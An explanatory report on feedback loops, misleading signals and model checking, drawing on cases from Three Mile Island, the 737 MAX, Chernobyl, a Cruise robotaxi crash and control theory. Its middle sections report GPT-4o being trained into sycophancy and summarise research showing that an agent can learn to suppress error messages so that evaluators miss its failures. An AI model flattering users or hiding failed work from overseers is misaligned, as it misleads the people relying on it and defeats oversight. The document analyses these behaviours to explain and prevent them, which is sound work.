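The time available for correction varies widely. An AI agent can delete a company's database in nine seconds, while a harmful product may do its damage over years and regulators may still act too late.

A deviation that grows exponentially at rate p takes ln(X/x)/p to grow from x, the smallest deviation the agent can detect, to X, the deviation that does serious harm. If X is 100 times x, an aircraft with the X-29's growth rate allows about 0.77 seconds. A sensor ten times as sensitive adds only 0.38 seconds, because the deviation grows tenfold in that time. Halving the growth rate doubles the time available, so it is usually better to slow the process down than to watch it more closely.

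The instability in the Chernobyl reactor in 1986 grew more slowly than the X-29's. From the final rise in power, Stein estimates a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, equivalent to that of a ten-foot broomstick, which is easy to balance. But the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods and switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down earlier. When the power began to climb, the automatic controller drove in its available rods at full speed, but they had too little effect and moved too slowly. Investigators later found that the rods' graphite tips had also briefly raised the power as they went in. Sensing the rise and deciding how to respond took little of the available time, but inserting the rods took longer than the time available.

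A loop can still be unsafe when its delay is within the budget. A person with a delay of 0.3 seconds can catch a long stick before it falls, but the stick still wobbles. The shower becomes unstable at k = 1.2, even though nothing in it runs away on its own. The agent needs time to spare, which it can get in several ways.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to act more slowly, either by using a smaller k or by waiting after each move. This takes more time and leaves disturbances uncorrected for longer. It also requires a process that stays where it is between corrections, so it doesn't help someone balancing a stick.

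Engineers can instead change the process so that it runs away more slowly or not at all. For most of aviation's history they designed aircraft to be stable. Stein points out that the tail of a stable aircraft has to push down against the lift of the wings, and that the aircraft has to carry the tail's weight. The X-29's designers chose instability to avoid these drawbacks.

Prediction replaces old information with an estimate of the present. People do this without thinking. When Suzuki and colleagues let ten students watch the virtual stick throughout, so that they could see when it was about to come within their control, eight of them on average began to move before they could control it. For robots, *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay* describes a system in which the operator works on a computer simulation of the distant scene. The simulation responds at once and the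 real robot follows later. But if the real robot meets something the simulation left out, the operator still learns of it late.

A faster inner loop handles urgent corrections close to the process and leaves slower decisions to someone else. Leong and Doyle suggest a demonstration in which a hand shaken in front of the face blurs, but a still hand stays much sharper when the head shakes just as fast. The same eye muscles are used both times, but they rely on slow visual feedback in the first case and on a fast reflex driven by the balance organs of the inner ear in the second. The robot equivalent is supervisory control, in which the operator sends a goal such as "grasp the block" and the robot closes the feedback loop locally. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, found that supervisory control had some advantages where direct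 control was difficult.

The X-29 needed an inner loop to fly. Its pilot decided where to go, and computers kept the nose from pitching out of control. An agent that depends on such a loop cannot take over when it fails, because the loop makes corrections that the agent is too slow to make. In Stein's words, "you eject or you die." By his figures, even very good electronic equipment fails once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so designers install several copies and let them vote. Outvoting one failed channel takes three channels, and outvoting two takes five. The X-29 carried three digital channels, with three simpler analogue ones as backup because voting cannot detect a design error that makes every copy produce the same wrong answer.

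## Signals that are wrong or measure the wrong thing

Many thermostats display a small flame while they are calling for heat. If the gas valve jams shut, the flame still appears, and anyone who glances at it will think the furnace is running. Unlike the slow shower, which gave the bather accurate feedback too late, the thermostat gives false feedback on time, so speeding it up would not help.

The flame is misleading because it shows the command instead of the actual state. In other cases, the sensor is faulty, or it works but measures something that usually, but not always, accompanies what matters. A person who judges an agent's work may also see only part of what the agent did.

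### A light that showed the command

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island 2 nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the accident, describes the next few hours in detail. At first the plant behaved as its designers intended. With the steam generators no longer carrying heat away from the reactor, its cooling water got hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to limit the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, though radioactive decay still gave off about 6 percent as much heat.

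After 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close. The power holding it open went off, and a light on the control panel indicated that the power was off. But the valve had stuck open. The light would have looked the same whether or not the valve had closed. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water kept escaping for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

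Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 3,800 litres of water a minute. The Commission concluded that this alone would have prevented damage to the core, even with the valve open. The operators turned the pumps down because of a second misleading signal. They judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally contains water with steam above it. A high level there usually means there is plenty of water throughout the system. This time the level rose while the reactor was losing water, because the leak was at the top of the tank and steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into it.

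The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill up, because a full tank makes the pressure hard to control. They cut the flow to less than 380 litres a minute and began draining water from the system. The water eventually fell below the top of the core, and the metal casing failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. Little radiation escaped, and the Commission expected no detectable increase in cancer.

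### One faulty vane

An angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane that turns with the airflow to measure the angle at which an aircraft's wing meets the air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the measured angle was high. It ran only in manual flight with the flaps up. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

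In October 2018 the left sensor failed on a nearly new MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) describes what followed. The failure was easy to notice because warning flags replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor, but the new one read 21° too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. The installation test could have caught the error, but the engineer did not record its results, and the photographs offered as proof that the sensor had passed were of another aircraft.

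On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew stopped it by switching off the electric motor control for the tail. They landed safely, but their report didn't mention this fix or the stall warning that had shaken the captain's control column throughout the flight.

The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610, with 189 people on board. The two vanes already differed by 21° as it accelerated down the runway. As the nose lifted, the captain's column began to shake. Because the computers also use the angle of attack to calculate speed and altitude, the captain's readings no longer matched the first officer's, and further warnings appeared. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used electric trim to raise it, which reset MCAS, and within seconds MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened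 about twenty times in five minutes.

The captain then handed over the controls without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer made shorter corrections, so each cycle left the tail further out of position. By the end, holding the nose up took a pull of 103 pounds (47 kg), over the 75 pounds that regulations allow. The aircraft dived into the sea, and everyone on board died. In March 2019 the same kind of malfunction caused a second MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing another 157 people, Global News reported.

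Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which allows up to one failure per 100,000 flight hours. It assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. KNKT argued that the rating should have been "hazardous", which allows only one failure per 10 million hours and generally requires two sensors. KNKT used the fleet's first 500,000 flight hours to estimate about one vane failure per million hours. This rough estimate, based on a single failure, is within the first limit but ten times the second.

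The MAX should also have had a working alert, AOA DISAGREE, for this fault. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing knew by 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, but kept delivering the aircraft without telling customers or the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. The alert did not count as "safety critical", but certification required it to work. HeraldNet's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max* reports that the alert did not work on 80 percent of MAX jets and that Boeing drafted a notice to customers but never sent it.

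If the AOA DISAGREE alert doesn't appear, either the vanes agree or the alert isn't working. KNKT concluded that the missing alert made the fault harder for pilots and mechanics to diagnose. After the flight to Jakarta, only the repair procedure for AOA DISAGREE would have fixed the problem, but the crew had no such alert to report.

### Approval as a stand-in

The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island correctly measured the water in one tank, but the operators used it to judge how much water was in the reactor. AI developers also rely heavily on indirect signals, because nobody has a way to directly measure whether a chatbot's answer helped its reader.

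In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it trained its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. An update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

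Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. A few expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Besides complimenting users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

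It is uncertain how much of this the thumbs ratings caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. In response, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. A sycophancy test is also an indirect measure, but it is closer to the harm than thumbs ratings are.

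### An evaluator who sees only the log

An evaluator with perfect judgement can still reward the wrong behaviour if they cannot see part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Earlier theory had assumed that these people see everything that happened.

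In one example, an AI agent installs two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. The second installation may fail, and the agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. An evaluator who finds nothing in the log about the second installation has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

To use made-up numbers, suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a silent log is missing a failure, and values the outcomes as follows.

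| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| installation succeeded | success | 10 | 10 |
| it failed, with errors visible | an error | −5 | −5 |
| it failed, with errors hidden | nothing | −7 | −1.4 |
| the agent did not try | nothing | 0 | −1.4 |

If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that leaves errors visible averages a reward of 2.5. One that hides them is worth 1.5 but appears to be worth 4.3, so training favours it. With these values, training favours leaving errors visible only if the evaluator is at least 71 percent sure that silence conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues calculated the corresponding threshold for their own example, and simulated agents switched behaviour where the theory predicted.

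A suspicious evaluator can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the evaluator assumes that silence means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the behaviour in the first example deceptive inflation. They prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, an agent trained on appearances that performs worse than the best agent must show at least one of these faults relative to it.

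Training could take account of what the evaluator can't see. This produced the best behaviour in three of four small tests, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck. It also requires knowing what the evaluator believes about the hidden parts, which is hard to establish outside a toy example. Even with that knowledge, the evaluator's feedback may never provide some of the information needed. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show how the evaluator would value the two cases.

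The proof covers an idealised evaluator and doesn't show how often real systems behave this way. Lang and colleagues cite two experiments from the same year, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that training with limited observation or time produces deceptive behaviour in practice. In the GPT-4o episode of 2025, users could see every word of an answer but not its consequences. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

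### When a wrong reading is worse than none

Operators accept a plausible false reading and interpret other evidence to fit it, whereas with a blank gauge they know that information is missing and have a reason to look elsewhere.

Operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of other evidence that the relief valve was open. The escaping steam passed through a drain pipe with a thermometer. Under one emergency procedure, operators were to treat a pipe temperature of 200 °F (93 °C) as a sign of an open valve, and under another they were to close a backup valve at 130 °F (54 °C). The pipe reached 285 °F (141 °C). But one of the valves had been leaking slightly for a while, so the pipe was often near 200 °F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, knew that the relief valve had opened, but assumed that it had closed again and that the pipe was still cooling down.

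Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm showed high water in the sump, the pit in the reactor building's floor that collects leaks. The temperature and pressure in the building rose. After an hour the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators shut them down to protect them. All of this pointed to a leak, and closing the backup valve would have stopped it.

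The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes for the operators' failure to notice that the relief valve was open. Nobody can know whether they would have turned to the backup valve sooner without a working light, but they would at least have had no reason to think that the relief valve had closed.

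The Lion Air aircraft comes closer to a controlled comparison because it flew with both kinds of fault. When the old sensor failed, the display showed flags, crews reported them, and mechanics worked on the problem until they replaced the sensor. The new sensor gave a wrong but believable reading, and MCAS acted on it.

A missing reading is safer than a wrong one only if the agent can do without it for a while. A pilot who loses one airspeed display can use the other, but someone balancing a stick with their eyes shut will drop it, even though they have no false information.

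### Checking a signal

When a light shows only what was commanded, the best remedy is to measure the state directly. Many gas furnaces have a sensor in the flame and close the gas valve if the burner does not light. At Three Mile Island, a switch moved by the valve would have been better than a light that depended on the valve's power supply. A flow meter in the drain pipe would have been better still, because the operators needed to know whether water was escaping. Similarly, an evaluator who could read the agent's commands as well as their output would see the instruction that suppresses errors.

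Adding a second sensor can reveal that one of them is wrong, but not which one. That is enough if the agent can safely do nothing. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only when both vanes agree, activates only once in response to a false angle, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull. The aircraft can fly without MCAS, so switching it off is reasonable when the vanes disagree. The X-29 could not fly without its computers, so it needed enough channels for the working ones to outvote a faulty one.

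Measurements of different quantities can also be checked against one another. In steady flight, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the climb angle. Less than three minutes after flight 610 lifted off, its nose was 3° up and it was climbing at about 1,500 feet a minute. At its ground speed of 322 knots, that is a climb angle of about 2.6°, so the angle of attack was probably below 1°. Turns and gusts make this estimate rough, but not enough to explain a 21° discrepancy.

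A similar check was possible at Three Mile Island. Water boils at a known temperature for any given pressure, and the control room had readings of both. Comparing them would have shown that the reactor's water reached boiling point less than six minutes into the accident, while the pressurizer level still seemed to show too much water. George Kunder, a technical manager who arrived at 4:45, had never before seen a high level together with low pressure. An agent that expects certain readings to go together can notice when they don't, although it needs statistics to decide how large a mismatch to take seriously.

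None of these checks works if old or missing data look like current data. The flags on the Lion Air captain's display were good design because they removed a number that the computer could not verify. The alarm printer at Three Mile Island fell more than two hours behind events, so even its newest line was out of date. Several other instruments reached the end of their scales, where a needle shows only that the true value is at least that high. Adding a time to each reading, and a clear mark for "off the scale" or "no data", takes little effort. Software needs the same marks because AI agents can treat a truncated file as complete.

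### Sensors that fail together

Adding sensors helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both will be wrong on one flight in a million. But if one failure in twenty is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which something such as ice or a maintenance mistake affects both sensors, both will be wrong about once in 20,000 flights. A third sensor exposed to the same cause barely improves that figure, and voting makes matters worse if two wrong sensors overrule a right one.

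The faulty sensor on flight 610 was probably miscalibrated during repair. Each sensor contains two resolvers, which turn the vane's angle into an electrical signal. The repair company checked them with an instrument that could measure either relative or absolute angles, but it had no written instructions for using the instrument. KNKT found that the wrong switch setting could bias both resolvers. The final test would not have revealed the error, because it used the same instrument with the same setting.

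Boeing's safety analysis had also assumed that sensor failures were independent. Boeing treated the loss of one angle-of-attack reading and a false reading from the other sensor as unrelated events, and rated their combination "beyond extremely improbable". But a single false reading was enough to activate MCAS, so the low probability of the combination offered no protection. On the Lion Air aircraft, the two kinds of failure occurred one after the other and were related, because a lost reading led a mechanic to install the sensor that then gave a false one.

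Signals that look separate may come from the same source. The first officer of flight 610 asked air traffic control what altitude the radar showed, and the controller answered 900 feet. Radar screens normally show an altitude that the aircraft transmits, so this was probably not an independent reading. A minute and a half later, the first officer asked for the speed over the ground, which was a better check because radar can measure it from the aircraft's movement.

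The best protection is to use sensors that work on different principles, come from different makers, and are maintained by different people. This makes a system more expensive to build and maintain, and it still can't rule out a cause of failure that nobody has thought of. Checks on AI models need the same variety. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its pre-release trial counted the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the trial. The expert testers, who judged the model in a different way, were the ones who noticed a problem.

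## How an agent finds out that its model of the world is wrong

An agent can test its model by using it to predict the next sensor reading and comparing the prediction with the actual reading. The difference, called the prediction error, may be noise, the small random variation in any measurement. The sensor may also be faulty, as on flight 610, or the model may be wrong, either because the process has changed or because it never worked as the agent supposed. An agent that mistakes one cause for another can make things worse, for example by adjusting a working furnace in response to a broken thermometer.

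### One surprising reading

Suppose a gas furnace has a thermometer in its exhaust pipe, and the controller predicts an exhaust temperature of 100 °C. Past errors have had a standard deviation of 2 °C, which means that about two-thirds of readings fall within 2 degrees of the prediction. The thermometer now reads 107 °C. The usual test divides the error by the standard deviation:

z = (107 − 100) / 2 = 3.5

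If the model is right and errors are normally distributed, an error this large in either direction occurs about once in 2,150 readings, so the controller should flag it.

The right threshold depends partly on how often the agent checks. A controller that checks once a minute and flags anything beyond 3 standard deviations raises a false alarm about every six hours. At 3.5 standard deviations, it raises one about every day and a half, and at 4, about every 11 days. But a higher threshold also misses more real faults.

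After a flag, noise is the easiest cause to rule out, because a second reading takes almost no effort. If errors are independent, two this large in a row would occur by chance about once in 4.6 million pairs. To tell a bad sensor from a bad model, the controller needs a different kind of signal, such as the temperature of the air leaving the furnace. If that temperature matches the model's prediction for it, the thermometer is more likely to be at fault. If both readings are off in the way a half-blocked vent would cause, the furnace has probably changed and the model no longer fits it.

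### Small errors in the same direction

This test treats each reading separately, so it is poor at catching a small, steady bias, such as exhaust that now runs about 2 degrees hotter than the model predicts.

| Reading (°C) | 102 | 103 | 101 | 104 | 100 | 103 | 102 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cumulative sum | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

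Every reading passes, since the largest error is only 2.5 standard deviations. The bottom row shows a cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up the errors after subtracting a small allowance from each, here 1 °C, so that ordinary noise doesn't accumulate:

new sum = max(0, old sum + error − 1)

With the alarm set at 10, the controller catches the bias on the eighth reading. A matching sum for negative errors would catch a bias in the other direction. With these settings, the two sums together take about 10 readings on average to detect a 2-degree bias. Testing single readings against 3 standard deviations takes about 44 and raises slightly more false alarms. But the cumulative sum would need two readings of 107 to raise an alarm, while the single-reading test would need only one, so engineers often run both.

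### Does good control require a model?

All this assumes that the agent has a model that can make predictions. A household thermostat works with almost no model, and theorists have long argued over whether better controllers can work without one.

The best-known argument that an agent can't regulate a system well without a model of it comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They call a regulator, their word for the agent, optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes. A regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes isn't optimal, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by favouring whichever outcome is already more common. If the two responses lead to the same outcome, a simpler regulator would use only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore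 always responds to a given state in the same way, and Conant and Ashby call this fixed mapping from states to responses a model.

An electrician who pulls the cellar cord only when the marker reads "on" is a model in this sense, but so is one who always pushes the breaker down without looking, because that is a fixed response too. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the supposed model could assign the same action to every state.

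John Wentworth goes further in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calling the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading in mathematics. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so a regulator that copies its input counts as a model. Even a corrected version would show only that the best regulator acts *as if* it had worked out the state from its readings; it would not show what happens inside the regulator. One reader commented that a regulator could achieve low entropy by letting the streets fill reliably with garbage. Another replied that Conant and Ashby had promised only regular outcomes, not desirable ones.

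Wentworth's repair adds conditions that force a regulator to keep a model. For example, a caretaker might read all of a building's gauges in the morning, carry only one note around, and not learn until noon which job needs doing. If the job is always the same, the note can be as short as "pull" or "leave". If it could be any of a wide range of jobs, the note has to preserve everything the gauges showed about the state of the building. Wentworth proves that what an agent stores is equivalent to the probability of each possible state, given the readings, when the agent decides optimally, receives information in stages, stores as little as it can, and may face enough different problems later. Real agents seldom decide optimally or store the bare minimum, so the result is a reason to expect them to keep a model but doesn't guarantee it.

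The internal model principle comes from mainstream control theory. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, studied linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. They showed that, to keep working when the system's properties change slightly, a regulator needs feedback of the variable it regulates and, inside the feedback loop, a model of whatever generates the outside signals.

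One example of such a model is an integrator added to the simple heater from the start of this report, which settled at 18 °C instead of 20. The integrator adds up the shortfall over time and supplies heat in proportion to the total, which grows until the room reaches 20 °C. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) gives the integrator as the familiar example of an internal model. Its total stays constant when there is no error, as a steady frost does, and in that sense it is a model of the frost.

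The controller's model has to match the type of disturbance. Suppose the integrator adds half a degree of warming per hour for each degree of shortfall, and the outdoor temperature drops by 1 °C per hour. The room then stays 2 degrees too cold for as long as the drop continues. To remove that error, the controller needs a second integrator. To cancel the daily rise and fall of temperature completely, it needs an internal oscillation with a 24-hour period.

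The two results appear to disagree about feedback. Conant and Ashby call it a primitive and inferior method because an error has to occur before the agent can correct it. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its skin senses the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood cools. The loop that responds to blood temperature acts only as a reserve. But the early response is feedforward, so it is only as good as the agent's model of the process. Francis and Wonham allow the process to change, and when it does, only feedback can reveal that the old response no longer fits.

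This strongly supports the claim that safe action needs feedback, though it applies to *perfect* regulation of a changing system, and a household can live with a room 2 degrees too cold. Wonham later restated the principle for a much wider class of systems, but *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) found one of the assumptions behind such general versions hard to motivate.

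Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both theorems define "model" so loosely that systems without a genuine model also qualify. Thobani holds that a genuine model makes predictions that represent parts of the world and that the agent can use. An agent needs such a model to test its prediction errors. The integrator corrects for a frost and a clogged burner in the same way, so its correction doesn't show which has occurred.

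In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that some agents succeed without a meaningful model. They prove that whenever an agent keeps a system within bounds, an observer can interpret the agent as having and updating beliefs about its environment. But these beliefs may be trivial, and another observer could attribute different ones to the same agent.

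### What a capable agent has to know

The case for models is stronger for agents that can do many different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that AI researchers now use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term narrowly to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They prove that if an agent is sufficiently capable, anyone who can set it enough different goals can extract such a model from its choices alone.

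Suppose a robot operates a switch that works 70 percent of the time. A researcher gives it two ways to succeed. It can press a blue button, after which the switch must work at most k times in 100 attempts, or a red button, after which the switch must work more than k times. A competent robot presses red when k is well below 70 and blue when k is well above. The value of k at which it changes buttons shows what it has learned about the switch.

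The error in the extracted probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability, n is the number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 50 percent and δ is 0.1, the limit is about 10 percentage points when n is 51 and about 3 when n is 501. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore know more about the world.

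For an outcome with a 1 percent probability, the limit on the model's error at n = 51 is about 2 percentage points, twice the probability. The agent could be good at 51-step tasks without having learned that this outcome ever happens. Richens and colleagues point out that imperfect agents need not learn about rare events, and accidents are usually rare. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model of the world.

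In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the extracted model became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although the extracted model is less accurate when the agent chooses partly at random.

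These theorems show that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan or compares its predictions with what happens. They also assume the probabilities never change, whereas an agent in the real world has to notice when they do.

### Why success may not test a model

In Wonham's general version of the principle, the outside world influences the controller only when the state leaves its target. As long as regulation is perfect, the controller runs on its internal model and receives no new information. Wonham quotes Mark Twain's teacher on the Mississippi, who told the young Twain to "steer by the shape that's in your head" and ignore the one before his eyes. But the riverbed shifts, and a pilot who steered only from memory would not discover a new sandbar until the boat hit it.

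A reading tests a model only if a rival model predicts something different. Statisticians measure this difference with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading under one model divided by its probability under the other. A car travelling straight at a steady speed behaves much the same on ice as on dry tarmac, so the ratio is close to 1, and an hour of smooth driving doesn't show the driver whether the road is icy. If gentle braking makes the wheels slip 80 percent of the time on ice and 1 percent of the time on a dry road, one slip gives a ratio of 80 in favour of ice. People who believed in the valve theory of the thermostat got no evidence against it from their daily routine, because the routine worked equally well under either theory.

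An agent must therefore sometimes probe, or act in order to learn. Trying the brakes on an empty stretch of road is a probe, and so was the electrician's extra pull of the cord to check whether the bulb was dead. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) proposes that AI agents probe routinely. They would repeat an action to see whether the same change follows each time, vary one factor while holding the others steady, and look over a wider area or a longer period if nothing seems to happen. Su assumes that every action leaves a difference the agent can observe. That assumption does not hold for silent failures, which produce no signal that anything went wrong.

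Small probes are safer but take longer. To check how the furnace responds to more gas, the controller could compare average exhaust temperatures at two gas settings. If the readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C and the extra gas should raise the temperature by 1 °C, the controller needs about 72 readings at each setting for the expected difference to equal three standard errors. An increase in gas that should raise the temperature by 4 °C requires only five readings at each setting, but it does more damage if the model is badly wrong.

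A probe can itself be dangerous, as when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test. Where possible, it is better to probe a copy or a sample than the process itself. At Moerdijk, that would have meant repeating the old catalyst tests before heating a full reactor.

### A robotaxi that misjudged a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the two into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

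A woman crossing against the signal walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her into the taxi's path. Nearly five seconds before the taxi reached her, its software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could lead to a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. A camera on the taxi recorded the Nissan hitting her. The software then lost track of her, apart from brief intervals, and the taxi gently accelerated. When she entered its lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead, immediate braking would have avoided her. The software commanded braking about half a second later, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

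| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | the software classifies the frontal impact as a side impact |
| 0.23 | the left front wheel runs over the woman |
| 1.78 | the taxi stops |
| 1.83 | it begins to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | the left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 | the software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi |
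| 8.8 | the taxi stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

She survived with severe injuries. Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over can be sensible after a bump from the side, and the software had modelled the collision as such a bump, with nobody in the way.

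Plenty of evidence contradicted this model. The software had correctly identified a pedestrian just in front of the taxi 0.3 seconds before the impact. Because people don't vanish, losing track of her should have counted as a large prediction error. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't recognise what they were. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the taxi did this while working as designed.

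The software eventually stopped the taxi because of a much simpler comparison. The left front wheel was turning at perhaps 20 mph while the taxi moved at no more than 7.7 mph, and this mismatch triggered a degraded mode that ended the drive. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). The software did this without ever recognising that there was a person under the taxi. An agent with a safe state available can retreat to it as soon as its predictions fail, and work out the reason later. The taxi had been in a safe state at 1.78 seconds but left it a twentieth of a second later.

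Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said its updated software would have kept the taxi still. Koopman recommends that a vehicle not move after a collision until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who may be underneath it, and that it wait briefly for a remote assistant. Cruise's assistants were connected to the taxi's video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

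Before that night, Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. That record was evidence about ordinary driving, but it provided almost no evidence about how the software would behave with an injured person under the car, because that situation had not come up.

The company's model of the crash was also wrong for several hours. Its managers had a 14-second video that ended before the taxi started moving again. Shortly after midnight, staff drafted a statement that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact, although a contractor at the scene had already photographed a trail of blood on the road. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28. At 3:45, before that alert, an engineer worked out from other data what had happened and told colleagues.

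By morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Senior managers had spent the night trying to correct press reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision, and the company kept leaving the dragging out of its account to journalists. Its staff also didn't point out the dragging to California's Department of Motor Vehicles when they met the next day. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel attributed the silence to poor judgement and found no intent to mislead, but Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

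### When people can trust their intuition

People also compare events with their expectations, often without being able to explain what bothered them. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who led a crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. Water had little effect on the fire, which was oddly quiet, and the living room was hotter than such a small fire should have made it. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and soon after, the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement, directly beneath them.

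Gary Klein had spent years studying experts with good intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had studied how intuition fails. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens next, and the person needs long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead generally don't, because there are no reliable patterns for them to learn through practice. Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

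They noted that professionals can be expert in some parts of their job and not in others. A pilot who lands several times a week has had plenty of feedback on landings, but perhaps none on a runaway tail trim outside a simulator.

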